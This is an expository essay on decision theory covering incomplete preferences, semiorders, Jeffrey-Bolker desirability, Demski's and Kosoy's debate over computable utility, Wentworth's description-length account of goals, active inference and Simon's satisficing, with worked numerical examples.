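With several functions, an option can be maximal without being best under any of them. Suppose the traveller could also go to a beach, which scores 6 on both functions. The beach scores below the scuba holiday on the first function and below the safari on the second, but neither holiday beats it on both, so all three are maximal. Jitendranath describes a stricter rule, proposed by the philosopher Isaac Levi, under which an option is permissible only if it is best under one of the functions or under a weighted average of them. Levi's rule excludes the beach, because its weighted average is always 6, while for any weights either the scuba holiday or the safari averages at least 7.

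A coin toss between the scuba holiday and the safari has an expected utility of 7 under both functions, so it is better than the beach. If she can toss a coin, the beach is no longer maximal, and Sen's rule excludes it too. Evren identifies conditions under which this holds generally. If the menu includes every mixture of its lotteries, a lottery is maximal exactly when it has the highest expected utility under some function in the set.

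His conditions require every function in the set to respect every strict preference, which Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem does not guarantee. The traveller's second function gives 10 to both the safari and the scuba holiday with $300, although she prefers the scuba holiday with $300. If she maximised that function, she might choose the safari, which isn't maximal.

### Losing fifty dollars between Monday and Tuesday

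Sen's rule can let the traveller lose money needlessly when she makes several choices in a row. In a puzzle by Brian Hedden, which Bradley discusses, one box contains tickets for the safari and another tickets for the scuba holiday. On Monday she puts $50 in either box, and on Tuesday she takes one of the boxes.

Suppose she puts the money in the safari box. On Tuesday she must choose between the safari with $50 and the scuba holiday without it. Both are maximal, so she may take the scuba holiday. But she could have had the scuba holiday with $50 by putting the money in the other box.

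Bradley finds each of three claims plausible, but they can't all be true: preferences can be incomplete, any maximal option is permissible, and it is irrational to take the box without the money. He reports that Adam Elga and Martin Peterson would give up the first claim, and that Hedden seems to favour giving up the third. Bradley gives up the second.

A simple way to give it up is to let Monday's plan restrict Tuesday's choice. If she plans on Monday to go on safari, she should take the safari box on Tuesday. Elga objects that someone offered the same two boxes on Tuesday with no earlier plan could take either, and that a past plan shouldn't matter if her preferences are the same. Eve faced a similar question when Satan offered her another slice of apple after the last one she had planned to take.

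Sarah Moss proposes that the traveller identify with one of her possible complete rankings and keep to it. If the traveller adopts the first function in the table, she puts the money in the scuba box and takes that box. If she adopts the second, she does the same with the safari box. She loses the money only if she follows one function on Monday and the other on Tuesday.

The puzzle is a weaker objection to incomplete preferences than the academic's losses were to circular preferences. The academic's preferences led her to pay for a post she could have kept for free, whereas the traveller's only allow her to lose $50. The traveller can always take the box with the money, which is also a maximal choice.

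### A single function that respects every preference

A single utility function can still be useful if we require less of it. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's for agents who can't compare every pair of lotteries. It gives such an agent one utility function that assigns a higher expected utility to a lottery she prefers and equal expected utilities to lotteries she is indifferent between. The converse can fail, so a higher expected utility doesn't always mean that she has a preference. Marcel Richter and Bezalel Peleg studied functions of this kind in 1966 and 1970, and economists now call them Richter-Peleg representations.

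Averaging the traveller's two functions produces a function that assigns 7 to both the scuba holiday and the safari, and 8 to either one with $50 added. This function respects both of her strict preferences, but it also ranks the scuba holiday with $50 above the safari without it, a preference she doesn't have. Nobody could tell from the equal values of the two plain holidays whether she is indifferent between them or unable to compare them.

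An option with the highest value on such a function is always maximal, because anything she strictly preferred to it would have a higher value. She can therefore use the function to find an acceptable choice, but she may not find every one that way. Offered the scuba holiday with $50 or the safari without it, she may take either, though only the scuba holiday has the highest value.

Gorno and Monteiro use three options to show that this problem doesn't come from a poor choice of function. The agent prefers a to c and can't rank b against either. Here a might be the scuba holiday with $50, b the safari, and c the scuba holiday without the money. The table compares the maximal options with those that get the highest value under two functions.

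| Menu | Maximal options | Highest if a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 | Highest if a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | a, b | a, b | a |
| b, c | b, c | b | b, c |
| a, c | a | a | a |
| a, b, c | a, b | a, b | a |

The first function fails on the second menu, and the second function fails on the first and last menus. No function succeeds on all of them. To select both options from the menu of a and b, and both from the menu of b and c, a function must give a and b the same value, and b and c the same value. Then a and c also have the same value, although the agent prefers a to c.

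A suitable function exists for any one menu, provided the preferences are transitive and have a Richter-Peleg representation. Gorno and Monteiro also prove that for each option there is a single function that gives it the highest value on every menu where it is maximal. For b, one such function gives 1 to a, 2 to b and 0 to c. An observer who knew which menu the agent faced could therefore always describe her as maximising some function, but might need a different function for a different menu.

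Aumann's 1962 paper included a theorem implying that, on suitable menus, every maximal lottery has the highest expected utility under some function of this kind. In a correction, Aumann (1964) withdrew the theorem as stated and showed that it holds if the continuity condition is stronger or if finitely many linear functions define the preferences.

Dropping completeness doesn't guarantee that a Richter-Peleg representation exists. When preferences are complete, a Richter-Peleg representation is an ordinary utility function, so the agent who puts safety before money has no such representation.

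### Cups that differ by a few grains of sugar

Someone can also have no preference between two things because she can't tell them apart. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, objected that standard utility theory assumes people can detect every difference in utility. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes his example. A man prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Luce imagines 401 cups, where the first contains one cube's worth of sugar and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five. The man is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, but he prefers the first to the last.

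As with sums of money a cent apart, transitivity would make him indifferent between all 401 cups, which he isn't, so no utility function represents his preferences. Luce solved this by giving up the transitivity of indifference but keeping that of strict preference.

The resulting preferences are called a *semiorder*. Instead of requiring any difference in utility to create a preference, they allow for a fixed threshold δ (delta), a positive number. The agent prefers x to y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ, and is indifferent when the two utilities differ by δ or less. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved that, with finitely many options, preferences have this form exactly when they meet three conditions:

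1. The agent doesn't prefer any option to itself.
2. If she prefers w to x and y to z, she also prefers w to z or y to x.
3. If she prefers w to x and x to y, then for any other option z, she prefers w to z or z to y.

Five cups are enough to show how the threshold works. Suppose each extra gram of sugar lowers the drinker's utility by 1, and the threshold is 1.5.

| Cup | Sugar | Utility | Cups she likes less |
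|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 g | 4 | C, D, E |
| B | 5 g | 3 | D, E |
| C | 6 g | 2 | E |
| D | 7 g | 1 | none |
| E | 8 g | 0 | none |

She is indifferent between neighbouring cups because their utilities differ by only 1. She prefers A to C because the difference of 2 is above the threshold. She has a preference in six of the ten pairs of cups.

Cup A has the highest utility, but she can't notice any improvement on B either. In general, she can't noticeably improve on x if no available option y has u(y) > u(x) + δ. If M is the highest available utility, this means u(x) must be at least M − δ. Here M − δ = 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, so only A and B qualify. If A runs out, M falls to 3 and the minimum falls to 1.5, so now C qualifies as well as B. If Luce's coffee drinker noticed only differences of more than 25 steps, the first 26 of his 401 cups would qualify.

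When utilities have a finite supremum but no maximum, the supremum replaces M, and the qualifying options are the ε-optimal ones with ε = δ. But ε is a tolerance someone chooses, whereas δ describes what the agent can notice.

The drinker can safely make a single choice by taking a cup that she can't noticeably improve on, but a series of such choices can leave her worse off. Suppose she has A and someone offers to swap it for B, then B for C, and so on to E. If she accepts every swap, she notices no loss at any step but ends up with a cup she likes noticeably less than A.

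Jitendranath shows how an agent with preferences of this kind can lose money. Suppose she starts with C and pays 4 cents to swap it for A. She then accepts 1 cent to swap A for B, and another cent to swap B for C. She now has the cup she started with and 2 cents less. (In the printed version, the agent ends up with the good she paid for, but the money is a pure loss only if she swaps back to the one she started with.) He concludes that such losses don't prove irrationality, because each swap for a bonus takes her to an option at least as good as the one she gives up.

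The example assumes that she notices a cent even though she doesn't notice a gram of sugar. If money counts towards the same utility, and a cent is worth less than the threshold, she has no preference between keeping A and swapping it for B plus a cent. She may accept the swap or keep the cup she has.

### Hidden rankings

The drinker can work out which of two neighbouring cups is better by comparing them with a third. She can't tell A from B directly, but she prefers A to C and doesn't prefer B to C, so A must have the higher utility. Comparing B and C with D shows that B is better than C, and comparing C and D with E shows that C is better than D. She prefers C to E but not to D, so D is better than E. She can therefore work out the complete ranking A, B, C, D, E from the preferences she notices. It is reasonable to say that she is ignorant of small differences in what she likes.

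The same method gives contradictory results for the holidays. She prefers the scuba holiday with $50 to the scuba holiday alone, but not to the safari, so the safari seems better than the scuba holiday. She also prefers the safari with $50 to the safari alone, but not to the scuba holiday, so the scuba holiday seems better than the safari.

No threshold can remove the contradiction, because the four options violate the second condition for a semiorder. Since she prefers each holiday with $50 to the same holiday without it, the condition requires her to prefer the scuba holiday with $50 to the safari, or the safari with $50 to the scuba holiday, and she has neither preference. The $50 must add more than δ to the utility of each holiday, so the combined utility of the two holidays with money exceeds that of the two without by more than 2δ. But because she has no preference between either holiday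 with money and the other without, the combined difference can be at most 2δ.

The contradiction disappears with only three of the options. If the scuba holiday with $50 has utility 2, the safari 1 and the scuba holiday alone 0, a threshold of 1.5 reproduces her preferences. Someone who saw her choose among those three could therefore mistake her for a person who overlooks small differences. Her choices rule this out once the safari with $50 is added as a fourth option.

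## A house on a plot: valuing and encoding sets of world states

The traveller and the coffee drinker compared single outcomes, but a goal can be a set of world states, any of which would satisfy it. Someone who wants a house on her plot doesn't care which brick goes where. Builders can lay sixty similar bricks in about 8 × 10⁸¹ different orders, and she would be equally happy with any of the resulting walls.

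In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) imagines sealing a team of builders in a chamber with food, lighting, power, materials, a blueprint and reasons to follow it. Left alone, the chamber tends towards a state with a finished house. If someone removes a few walls at night, the builders replace them the next day. If someone scrambles the chamber so badly that no builders are left, no house gets built. Flint calls the states from which the house still gets built the *basin of attraction*, and the states with a finished house the *target configuration set*. He calls the whole chamber an *optimizing system* because it moves from any state in a large basin to a much smaller target set, despite disturbances on the way.

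The target set may have one member or many. A program that finds the square root of two by making repeated small corrections to a guess ends at the same number even if someone overwrites the guess. But a ball in a valley with several low points may come to rest in any of them, and a tree that loses some branches grows into a different final shape.

The simplest utility function for such a goal gives 1 to every state in the target set and 0 to all others. Every finished house then ties for best, and the target set is a level set. But most clients prefer some finished houses to others, and they often have to decide whether to build before they know which house they will get. They therefore need a value for the event "there is a house on this plot", which covers both good and bad houses.

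### The value of an event

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that the value of an event, which he called its desirability, is an average over the ways it can happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives his rule. Divide an event E into parts E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ, exactly one of which happens whenever E does. Then

Des(E) = P(E₁ | E) × Des(E₁) + … + P(Eₙ | E) × Des(Eₙ),

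where P(E₁ | E) is the probability of E₁ given that E happens.

Suppose the client can order a brick house or a wooden one. The foundations under a brick house may hold or fail, and a wooden house may face north or south. These four states are equally likely:

| Event | One way it can happen | Another way | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brick house | foundations hold: 10 | foundations fail: 0 | 5 |
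| Wooden house | faces north: 6 | faces south: 6 | 6 |

The best of the four states belongs to the worse event. If the client can choose only the material, she should order wood. If she could also make sure the foundations held, she could choose a smaller event, "a brick house on sound foundations", which is worth 10. If she thought the foundations under a brick house had a 60% chance of holding, brick would also be worth 6, and at any higher chance it would be better than wood.

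The event "a brick house or a wooden house" is worth (10 + 0 + 6 + 6)/4 = 5.5, between the values of its two parts. Jeffrey's theory requires this in general, under a condition called Averaging. If two events can't both happen, the event that one or the other happens is never better than both or worse than both. Adding more ways to get a house can therefore make "there is a house" less desirable.

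Jeffrey treated actions as events too, so the value of "I order a brick house" depends on what is likely given that she orders one. Savage's theory requires outcomes to be described in every detail that matters. If someone enjoys lemonade more on hot days, as in the encyclopedia's example, one of the outcomes has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But the theory also requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that leads to this outcome when the weather is cold. Jeffrey's theory avoids this difficulty because it ranks only events that the agent thinks possible.

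### Best events

In the 1960s the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that preferences over events have a representation of Jeffrey's kind if they are complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy both Averaging and a condition that connects preferences with how likely events are. The collection of events must also be *atomless*, which means that every event in it divides into smaller ones. For example, "There is a house on the plot" divides into the cases where a certain coin lands heads and the cases where it lands tails, each of those divides according to a second toss, and so on. Any description can be made more detailed, so no event in the collection is a complete world state.

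Such a collection never has a unique best event. Suppose an event has the highest desirability, 10, and is split in two according to the result of a coin toss. Its desirability is an average of the desirabilities of the two halves. Neither half can have a desirability above 10, so both must be at 10, and the event ties with its halves.

There may also be no best event. Suppose a house is worth x, the share of the day its garden gets sun, and x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The event "x is above 0.9" is worth 0.95, "x is above 0.99" is worth 0.995, and moving the threshold closer to 1 always gives a better event. The event "x is exactly 1" would be worth 1, but Jeffrey's ranking excludes it because it has probability zero.

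The preferences in Bolker's theorem also reveal less about the agent than those in Savage's. On one account of the client's attitudes, a dry house is worth 1, a leaky one is worth −1, and the two are equally likely. On another, a dry house is worth 2/3 and has probability 3/4, while a leaky one is worth −2 and has probability 1/4. "There is a house" is worth 0 on both accounts. Excluding half of the dry cases by a coin toss leaves an event worth −1/3 on the first account and −0.4 on the second. On both accounts, an event is better the larger its share of dry cases, so the ranking of all events made from dry and leaky cases is the same. The client's preferences therefore don't show whether she thinks the probability of a leak is 1/2 or 1/4.

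According to the encyclopedia, this ambiguity disappears if preferences are unbounded. The ambiguity may be one reason economists, who traditionally infer beliefs from choices, have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. The philosopher James Joyce thinks the theory is right on this point, because reasonable conditions on preferences alone shouldn't be enough to fix a person's beliefs.

### Demski's case against utility on complete worlds

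Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses Jeffrey's and Bolker's framework to criticise a view he calls *reductive utility*. It has three parts:

- An agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe.
- Its utility function gives each of these configurations a real number.
- A computer could calculate that number from a description of the configuration.

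One problem with this view is that people don't care about elementary particles as such. If a world is an arrangement of quarks and the client wants a house, her utility function has to contain a method for recognising houses in that arrangement. The same applies to an agent that values beauty or consciousness. Demski prefers to start from what the agent can think about, so that tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks. The agent gives values directly to events such as "there is a house on the plot". These values must be consistent with one another under Jeffrey's rule, but the agent need not derive them from the utilities of complete worlds, and complete worlds need not exist.

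His other main objection concerns computability. Suppose an infinite string of zeros and ones describes each world. A utility function is computable if some program can take any world's string and any tolerance ε, print a number within ε of that world's utility, and stop. Such a function must be continuous.

1. The program stops, so it has read only finitely many digits, say the first k.
2. It would print the same number for any other world whose first k digits are the same.
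3. That number is within ε of the utility of both worlds, so their utilities differ by at most 2ε.

Digits far enough along the string can therefore make only a tiny difference to utility. This rules out the preferences of the immortal agent who gets 10 for pressing a button on any day and −10 for never pressing it. Let digit n be 1 if she presses the button on day n and 0 otherwise, and set the tolerance at 1. Given an endless string of zeros, the program must print a number between −11 and −9 after reading finitely many digits, say a million. It would print the same number for a world where she first presses the button on day 1,000,001, although that world is worth 10.

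If pressing the button on day n were worth 1/n and never pressing it were worth 0, utility would be computable. A program that had read 100 zeros could print 0 and be within 0.01 of the right answer.

If every infinite string of zeros and ones describes a possible world, the third part of reductive utility, that the utility function is computable, implies that there is at least one best world. The set of worlds is then compact, and a computable function on it is continuous, so by the extreme value theorem the utility function is bounded and reaches a maximum. An agent could not then have the preferences described in the ever-better wine and the St Petersburg game. Demski notes that a defender of reductive utility might welcome the loss of such paradoxes, but anyone who thinks these preferences are legitimate has a reason to reject the view.

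Demski argues that an agent can have such preferences without being able to compute the utility of every world, because she only needs to update her expectations. Suppose the agent with the button initially gives probability 1/2 to never pressing it, 1/4 to pressing it on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, and so on. Her expected utility is 0. After one day without a press, the probability that she will ever press it falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and her expected utility falls to about −3.3. After two days it is −6, and all these values are easy to calculate. She would in fact press the button at once, because that would give her 10 for certain.

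### Kosoy's reply

In a review of Demski's post, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy agrees that defining utility on physical configurations is a problem, since an agent's understanding of physics can change while it still cares about the same things. But she thinks Jeffrey's framework offers at most a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent describes events and how observations change their desirability. She also thinks the framework is unnecessary, because infra-Bayesian physicalism addresses the problem and keeps a utility function. That theory has its own drawbacks, including a different notion of expected value.

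She doubts that we need utility functions that no program can compute, and gives an example in which updating expectations doesn't help. Suppose coin tosses select a random computer program at the beginning of time, and the button is pressed on day n if that program stops after exactly n steps. Simulating any number of days is easy, but the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program stops. This probability is called Chaitin's constant, and no program can compute it to arbitrary accuracy.

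To see why, suppose we knew the first 20 binary digits of this probability. We could run all programs side by side until the combined probability of those that had stopped reached the number these digits form. Any program of 20 digits or fewer that was still running would never stop, because stopping would add at least 1/2²⁰ to the total and make one of the known digits wrong. With enough digits, we could tell whether any given program stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. If Ω is the probability of a press, the agent's expected utility is 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω) = 20Ω − 10, which is also impossible to compute.

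Kosoy's example shows that valuing events doesn't always make expected utility computable. Expected utility is still sometimes easy to compute when the utility of a whole world isn't, as with the agent who started with a probability of 1/2 of never pressing. The example also doesn't count against valuing houses directly. Demski later acknowledged that he had combined three separate points in one contrast: agents can have beliefs about events without complete worlds, they can value events without complete worlds, and uncomputable utility seems less strange once they do.

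He would go further and replace the utility function with *logical induction*, a theory in which an agent may revise its expectations in any way that isn't too easy to exploit with bets. He grants that if waiting had a real benefit, such an agent might postpone pressing the button forever while always expecting to press it later. He thinks people who built a system that did this might strongly object, and he regards preventing it as a problem for AI alignment.

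### Utility as the length of a description

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (2021) starts from Flint's house and develops another account of goals. He treats pursuing a goal as making the world easier to describe in a suitable code.

A code gives each world state its own string of bits (zeros and ones). Descriptions are shortest on average when common states have short strings, just as Morse code uses a single dot for the common letter E and four signals for the rare letter Q. The ideal length for a state with probability P(x) is −log₂ P(x) bits, so a state with probability 1/2 gets one bit and one with probability 1/8 gets three. Lengths need not be whole numbers, because a code can encode many states together and share the bits among them.

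A code designed for an imaginary world in which houses are common assigns short strings to states with a house on the plot and long strings to states with a pile of lumber. Under this code, builders who turn the lumber into a house shorten the description of the world.

Wentworth's post shows that any expected utility maximiser fits this pattern. For finitely many states, the argument is as follows.

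1. Choose any positive number a, and give each state x a weight of e^(a·u(x)), where u(x) is its utility. The weights are positive, and they are larger for better states.
2. Divide each weight by Z, the sum of all the weights. The results add up to 1, so they are probabilities: P(x) = e^(a·u(x))/Z.
3. The code length of x is then −log₂ P(x) = log₂ Z − (a/ln 2) × u(x).
4. Since log₂ Z is the same for every state, the average code length is a constant minus a positive multiple of expected utility. Whatever raises one lowers the other.

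Conversely, given any code of this kind, an agent that minimises the average code length maximises the expected value of u(x) = log P(x).

With a = ln 2, each extra unit of utility doubles a state's weight and saves exactly one bit. Suppose the client's plot can be in one of four states:

| State | Utility | Weight | Probability in the imaginary world | Code length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
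| Pile of lumber | 0 | 1 | 1/9 | 3.17 |
| Wooden house | 1 | 2 | 2/9 | 2.17 |
| Brick house | 1 | 2 | 2/9 | 2.17 |
| Stone house | 2 | 4 | 4/9 | 1.17 |

The wooden and brick houses have equal utility, so their strings are equally long. A builder who is equally likely to produce a stone house or leave a pile of lumber offers an expected utility of 1 and an average string length of (3.17 + 1.17)/2 = 2.17 bits, the same as a builder who is certain to produce a wooden house.

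The number a is arbitrary. With a = 2 ln 2, the lengths are 4.64, 2.64, 2.64 and 0.64 bits, and each additional unit of utility shortens the length by two bits. The client's choices stay the same, as they do when we multiply all her utilities by a positive number.

### Entropy and divergence

The average code length is the sum of two quantities. The *entropy* of the actual distribution of states is the average length under the best code for that distribution, and it measures how unpredictable the state is. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* is the average number of extra bits used when the code was designed for a different distribution. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

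The table applies this to three ways the plot could turn out, using the code with a = ln 2.

| Actual probabilities | Expected utility | Entropy | Divergence | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 for each state | 1 | 2 | 0.17 | 2.17 |
| Same as in the imaginary world | 1.33 | 1.84 | 0 | 1.84 |
| Stone house for certain | 2 | 0 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

Wentworth concludes that a utility maximiser makes the world more predictable and brings it closer to the imaginary one. The second and third lines show that these aims can conflict. Matching the imaginary world exactly would give the client a 1/9 chance of a pile of lumber, and she would rather have the stone house for certain. A reader of Wentworth's post similarly observed that an agent with full control would bring about the best state. Wentworth replied that the divergence still determines which state is best. Without it, a certain pile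 of lumber would be as good as a certain stone house, since both have zero entropy.

If the agent can't change the entropy, only the divergence matters, so the agent's goal is to make the world resemble the imaginary one as closely as possible. Wentworth describes a way to treat entropy as fixed even when the agent seems able to change it. Suppose an agent can let either a coin or a die determine some result. If the description of the world includes both the coin toss and the die roll, the total entropy is the same whichever one the agent uses. In the imaginary world, all outcomes of the extra details are then equally likely.

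### A code always has a shortest string

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that code lengths can't fall below zero, while some utilities have no upper limit. Someone who always wants more paperclips has no best state, but a code must have a shortest string, and the state it encodes would be the best one.

He is right that some string must be the shortest. Probabilities add up to 1, so only finitely many of them can reach any given positive size, as with the intervals for levels of safety. So one state, or finitely many tied states, must have the highest probability and the shortest string.

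Suppose an agent's utility is u(n) = n, where n is the number of paperclips, and the state with one paperclip has a code length of 10 bits. Its probability is then 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024. All states with more paperclips are better, so each must have a higher probability. There are infinitely many such states, but at most 1,024 states can have a probability of 1/1,024 or more. Starting with a longer code doesn't help, because even 100 bits would leave room for at most 2¹⁰⁰ states, which is still finite.

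The same argument excludes some bounded utility functions. The owner of the ever-better wine can have utilities that stay below 1, but infinitely many days are better than the first, so no code fits her preferences. No code fits an agent with infinitely many states tied for best, either. Wentworth mentions an agent that gives every whole number of paperclips a utility of 1, which makes all the weights equal and their sum infinite. A code can exist, however, when utilities have no lower limit. If state n has utility −n for n = 1, 2, 3, ... and a = ln 2, then its weight is 2⁻ⁿ and its code length is n. The weights add up to 1.

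Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied to Kokotajlo that the more paperclips a world has room for, the more bits it takes to describe that world before anyone improves it. If at most 10 paperclips are possible, an unimproved world might take 100 bits and the best one 1 bit. If 10¹⁰⁰ are possible, an unimproved world might take 10¹⁰¹ bits and the best one still 1 bit. This answers the objection for any finite limit, but it doesn't provide a single code for an agent whose utility has no limit.

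In his reply, Wentworth deals with that case by capping the number of paperclips, working out the code lengths, and then raising the cap. With a = ln 2 and a cap of N, the weights are 2, 4, 8, …, 2ᴺ, which add up to 2ᴺ⁺¹ − 2. The table gives the code lengths to the nearest bit.

| Cap on paperclips | Length for 10 paperclips | Length for 12 paperclips | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 9 | 2 |
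| 100 | 91 | 89 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 991 | 989 | 2 |

As the cap rises, both lengths grow without limit, but they always differ by 2 bits. Wentworth therefore drops the common part, log₂ Z, and keeps only the differences. This amounts to not dividing the weights by Z, which leaves an *improper distribution*, one whose total is infinite. Bayesian statisticians sometimes use such distributions. Real numbers take infinitely many bits to specify exactly, so information theorists do something similar and measure their lengths relative to a fixed precision.

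This reply preserves the ranking but doesn't provide a code, because no string has a length of infinity minus 12. The remaining differences in length are just differences in utility multiplied by a constant. For gambles like the St Petersburg game, even the relative lengths have no finite average. The mathematician Leon Lang noted in a review of Wentworth's post that the argument as written assumes a finite world. In a finite world, it covers every utility function, including those with several best states. A code on an infinite set of states can represent an agent only if it has a finite, nonzero number of best outcomes.

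### Do bits measure difficulty?

A reader, localdeity, questioned whether "compression" is a good description of pursuing a goal. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible world states, and an agent dislikes a random quarter of them and likes the rest. Specifying any state takes 100 bits, and specifying one that the agent likes takes log₂(3/4 × 2¹⁰⁰) = 99.58 bits. Satisfying the agent completely therefore saves only 0.42 bits, even if the agent cares a great deal about the difference.

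Wentworth replied that this is an advantage of his account. An agent that likes three quarters of all states has an easy goal, and satisfying it will rarely interfere with anyone else. Utilities can't show this, because multiplying them all by 0.00001 changes nothing about the agent, so no change in utility is large or small in itself. He claimed that bits do measure size in a meaningful way.

For a goal that is just a set of states, he has a point, since the number of bits depends only on the set's size. But when utilities come in degrees, the code lengths depend on the arbitrary number a, so bits have no more absolute meaning than units of utility. For example, moving from the pile of lumber to the stone house saves two bits with a = ln 2 and four with a = 2 ln 2.

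localdeity also gave an example in which equal savings require unequal effort. A wall has 10 rows of 10 pigeonholes, and someone has 10 heavy rocks. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row, a second wants them in the left-hand column, and a third wants them in the top row. If the rocks are interchangeable, there are about 17 trillion ways to place them, and each person wants exactly one of these. All three goals therefore save about 44 bits, but filling the top row takes far more work.

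Wentworth answered that work matters because energy is scarce and could improve other parts of the world. A full description would include those other parts, so the energy spent on the top row would lengthen the description elsewhere. localdeity replied that a robot might use as much energy to turn one huge stone die as to arrange 1,000 small ones. Fixing the result of one die saves about 2.6 bits, and fixing the results of 1,000 saves about 2,585.

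Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe a kind of difficulty that bits do measure. Their agent draws options at random from a reference set until it finds one in a target set. If each draw hits the target with probability p, the agent needs 1/p draws on average. They want a measure of difficulty that varies continuously with p, rises as p falls, and adds up over stages, so that narrowing 100 options to 10 and then 10 to 1 is as difficult in total as narrowing 100 to 1. Only −log p and its positive multiples meet these conditions.

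An agent that likes three quarters of all states needs 4/3 random draws on average to get one it likes, which corresponds to log₂(4/3) = 0.42 bits. Scattering the rocks at random would take about 17 trillion attempts to fill the top row, and just as many to fill the bottom one. The 44 bits therefore measure how hard the goal is to reach by luck. A person who knows where the top row is doesn't have to search for it, but she still has to move the heavy rocks there.

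### Active inference

In his post, Wentworth guessed that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had probably worked all this out already. Friston is the main figure behind *active inference*, a theory in which an agent's goal is a probability distribution over states or observations, with higher probabilities for those it prefers. Another reader of the post, mattmacdermott, confirmed the similarity. Friston often builds this distribution from a utility function with the same formula, P(x) = e^(a·u(x))/Z, and Wentworth's average code length is one part of the quantity that Friston's agents minimise.

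The other part rewards actions that are likely to provide information. According to *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), removing this part leaves ordinary expected utility maximisation.

An active inference agent and an expected utility maximiser can choose differently. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) considers the simplest case, in which the agent can observe the state directly and knows the probable effects of its actions. The agent then minimises only the divergence between the states it expects and the states it prefers. With a = ln 2, a certain stone house has a divergence of 1.17 bits. An even chance of a stone or a brick house has a divergence of 0.67 bits, so an active inference agent would prefer the gamble, although its expected utility is 1.5 instead of 2. With a = 3 ln 2, the divergence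 is 0.34 bits for the certain stone house and 0.84 bits for the gamble, so the agent would take the stone house. Changing a can therefore change what an active inference agent chooses, though it makes no difference to an expected utility maximiser.

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, found that little attention had been paid to how to specify the preferred distribution. They compared four simulated agents navigating a grid. The agents had either a strong preference for the goal (a hard goal) or a weaker one (a soft goal), with or without intermediate goals. Agents with intermediate goals performed best overall, but they learned less about how their actions changed their position.

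Da Costa and colleagues prove that an active inference agent maximises reward if its preferred distribution gives positive probability only to the best possible sequences of states. If several sequences tie for best, the distribution divides the probability equally among them, so two tied states each get probability 1/2. The divergence from this distribution is then 1 bit if the agent is certain to reach a particular one of the two, 0 if it has an even chance of reaching each, and infinite if it has any chance of reaching a worse state. The agent therefore strictly prefers a coin toss between the two states to either one for certain, whereas an expected utility maximiser would be indifferent.

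## Stopping at good enough: thresholds, satisficing and quantilizers

The client who wants a house on her plot could keep comparing designs for years, or she could take the first one that meets her needs. Taking the first is an example of *satisficing*, which means accepting an option that meets a set standard without looking for a better one.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon (1955) describes a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. An offer has a pay-off of 1 if it reaches that price and 0 if it doesn't. Simon raises the objection that $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, but a rational seller would prefer $25,000. He replies that the seller may never have both offers in front of him, because buyers come one at a time and he has to accept or reject each offer before he sees the next. He adds that if extra money soon stops mattering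 much to the seller, a two-valued pay-off is a fair approximation to the seller's preferences.

The method saves a great deal of thought. Simon estimated that in the middle of a chess game, the players can make their next eight moves each in about 10²⁴ different sequences. By looking only for a clearly good move, he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences in each of two positions.

It also works without exchange rates between goals. Someone looking for a flat can require a rent of at most 1,200 and a commute of at most 30 minutes without deciding how much rent a minute of commuting is worth. Several flats may pass, or none may.

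### Setting the price

A seller who wants the highest average price also uses a threshold. Simon shows that each day the seller should accept any offer above what he can expect to get by waiting. Suppose the seller has three days, receives one offer a day, and must take the third if he has refused the first two. Each offer is equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000.

1. On day 3 he accepts whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average.
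2. On day 2 he should therefore accept anything above $15,000. Half of all offers are, and they average $17,500, so with two days left he can expect (17,500 + 15,000)/2 = $16,250.
3. On day 1 he should accept anything above $16,250. His average price over the three days is then about $16,953.

If he had set his minimum at $15,000 on both of the first two days, his average price would have been $16,875, only $78 less. Taking the first offer would have brought him $15,000 on average.

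The calculation requires the probabilities of all future offers, and Simon doubts that sellers have them. He expects a real seller to start with a high price, watch what buyers offer, and adjust. He suggests more generally that people raise their standards when acceptable options are easy to find and lower them when such options are hard to find.

### A target that nothing can reach

*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) studies what happens when the standard is too high and doesn't fall. A simulated agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines that each pay 1 or 0, with a different, unknown probability of paying 1. To score each machine, the agent subtracts the standard from the machine's average pay-off and multiplies the result by the machine's share of past trials. It then plays the machine with the highest score.

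Suppose an agent has tried one machine 60 times and another 40 times, and the machines pay 0.5 and 0.7 on average. Each machine's score is its share of the trials times its average minus the target. With a target of 0.6, the scores are 0.6 × (−0.1) = −0.06 and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The agent plays the second machine, which is both good enough and the better of the two. If that machine's average holds, its score rises further as its share of trials grows.

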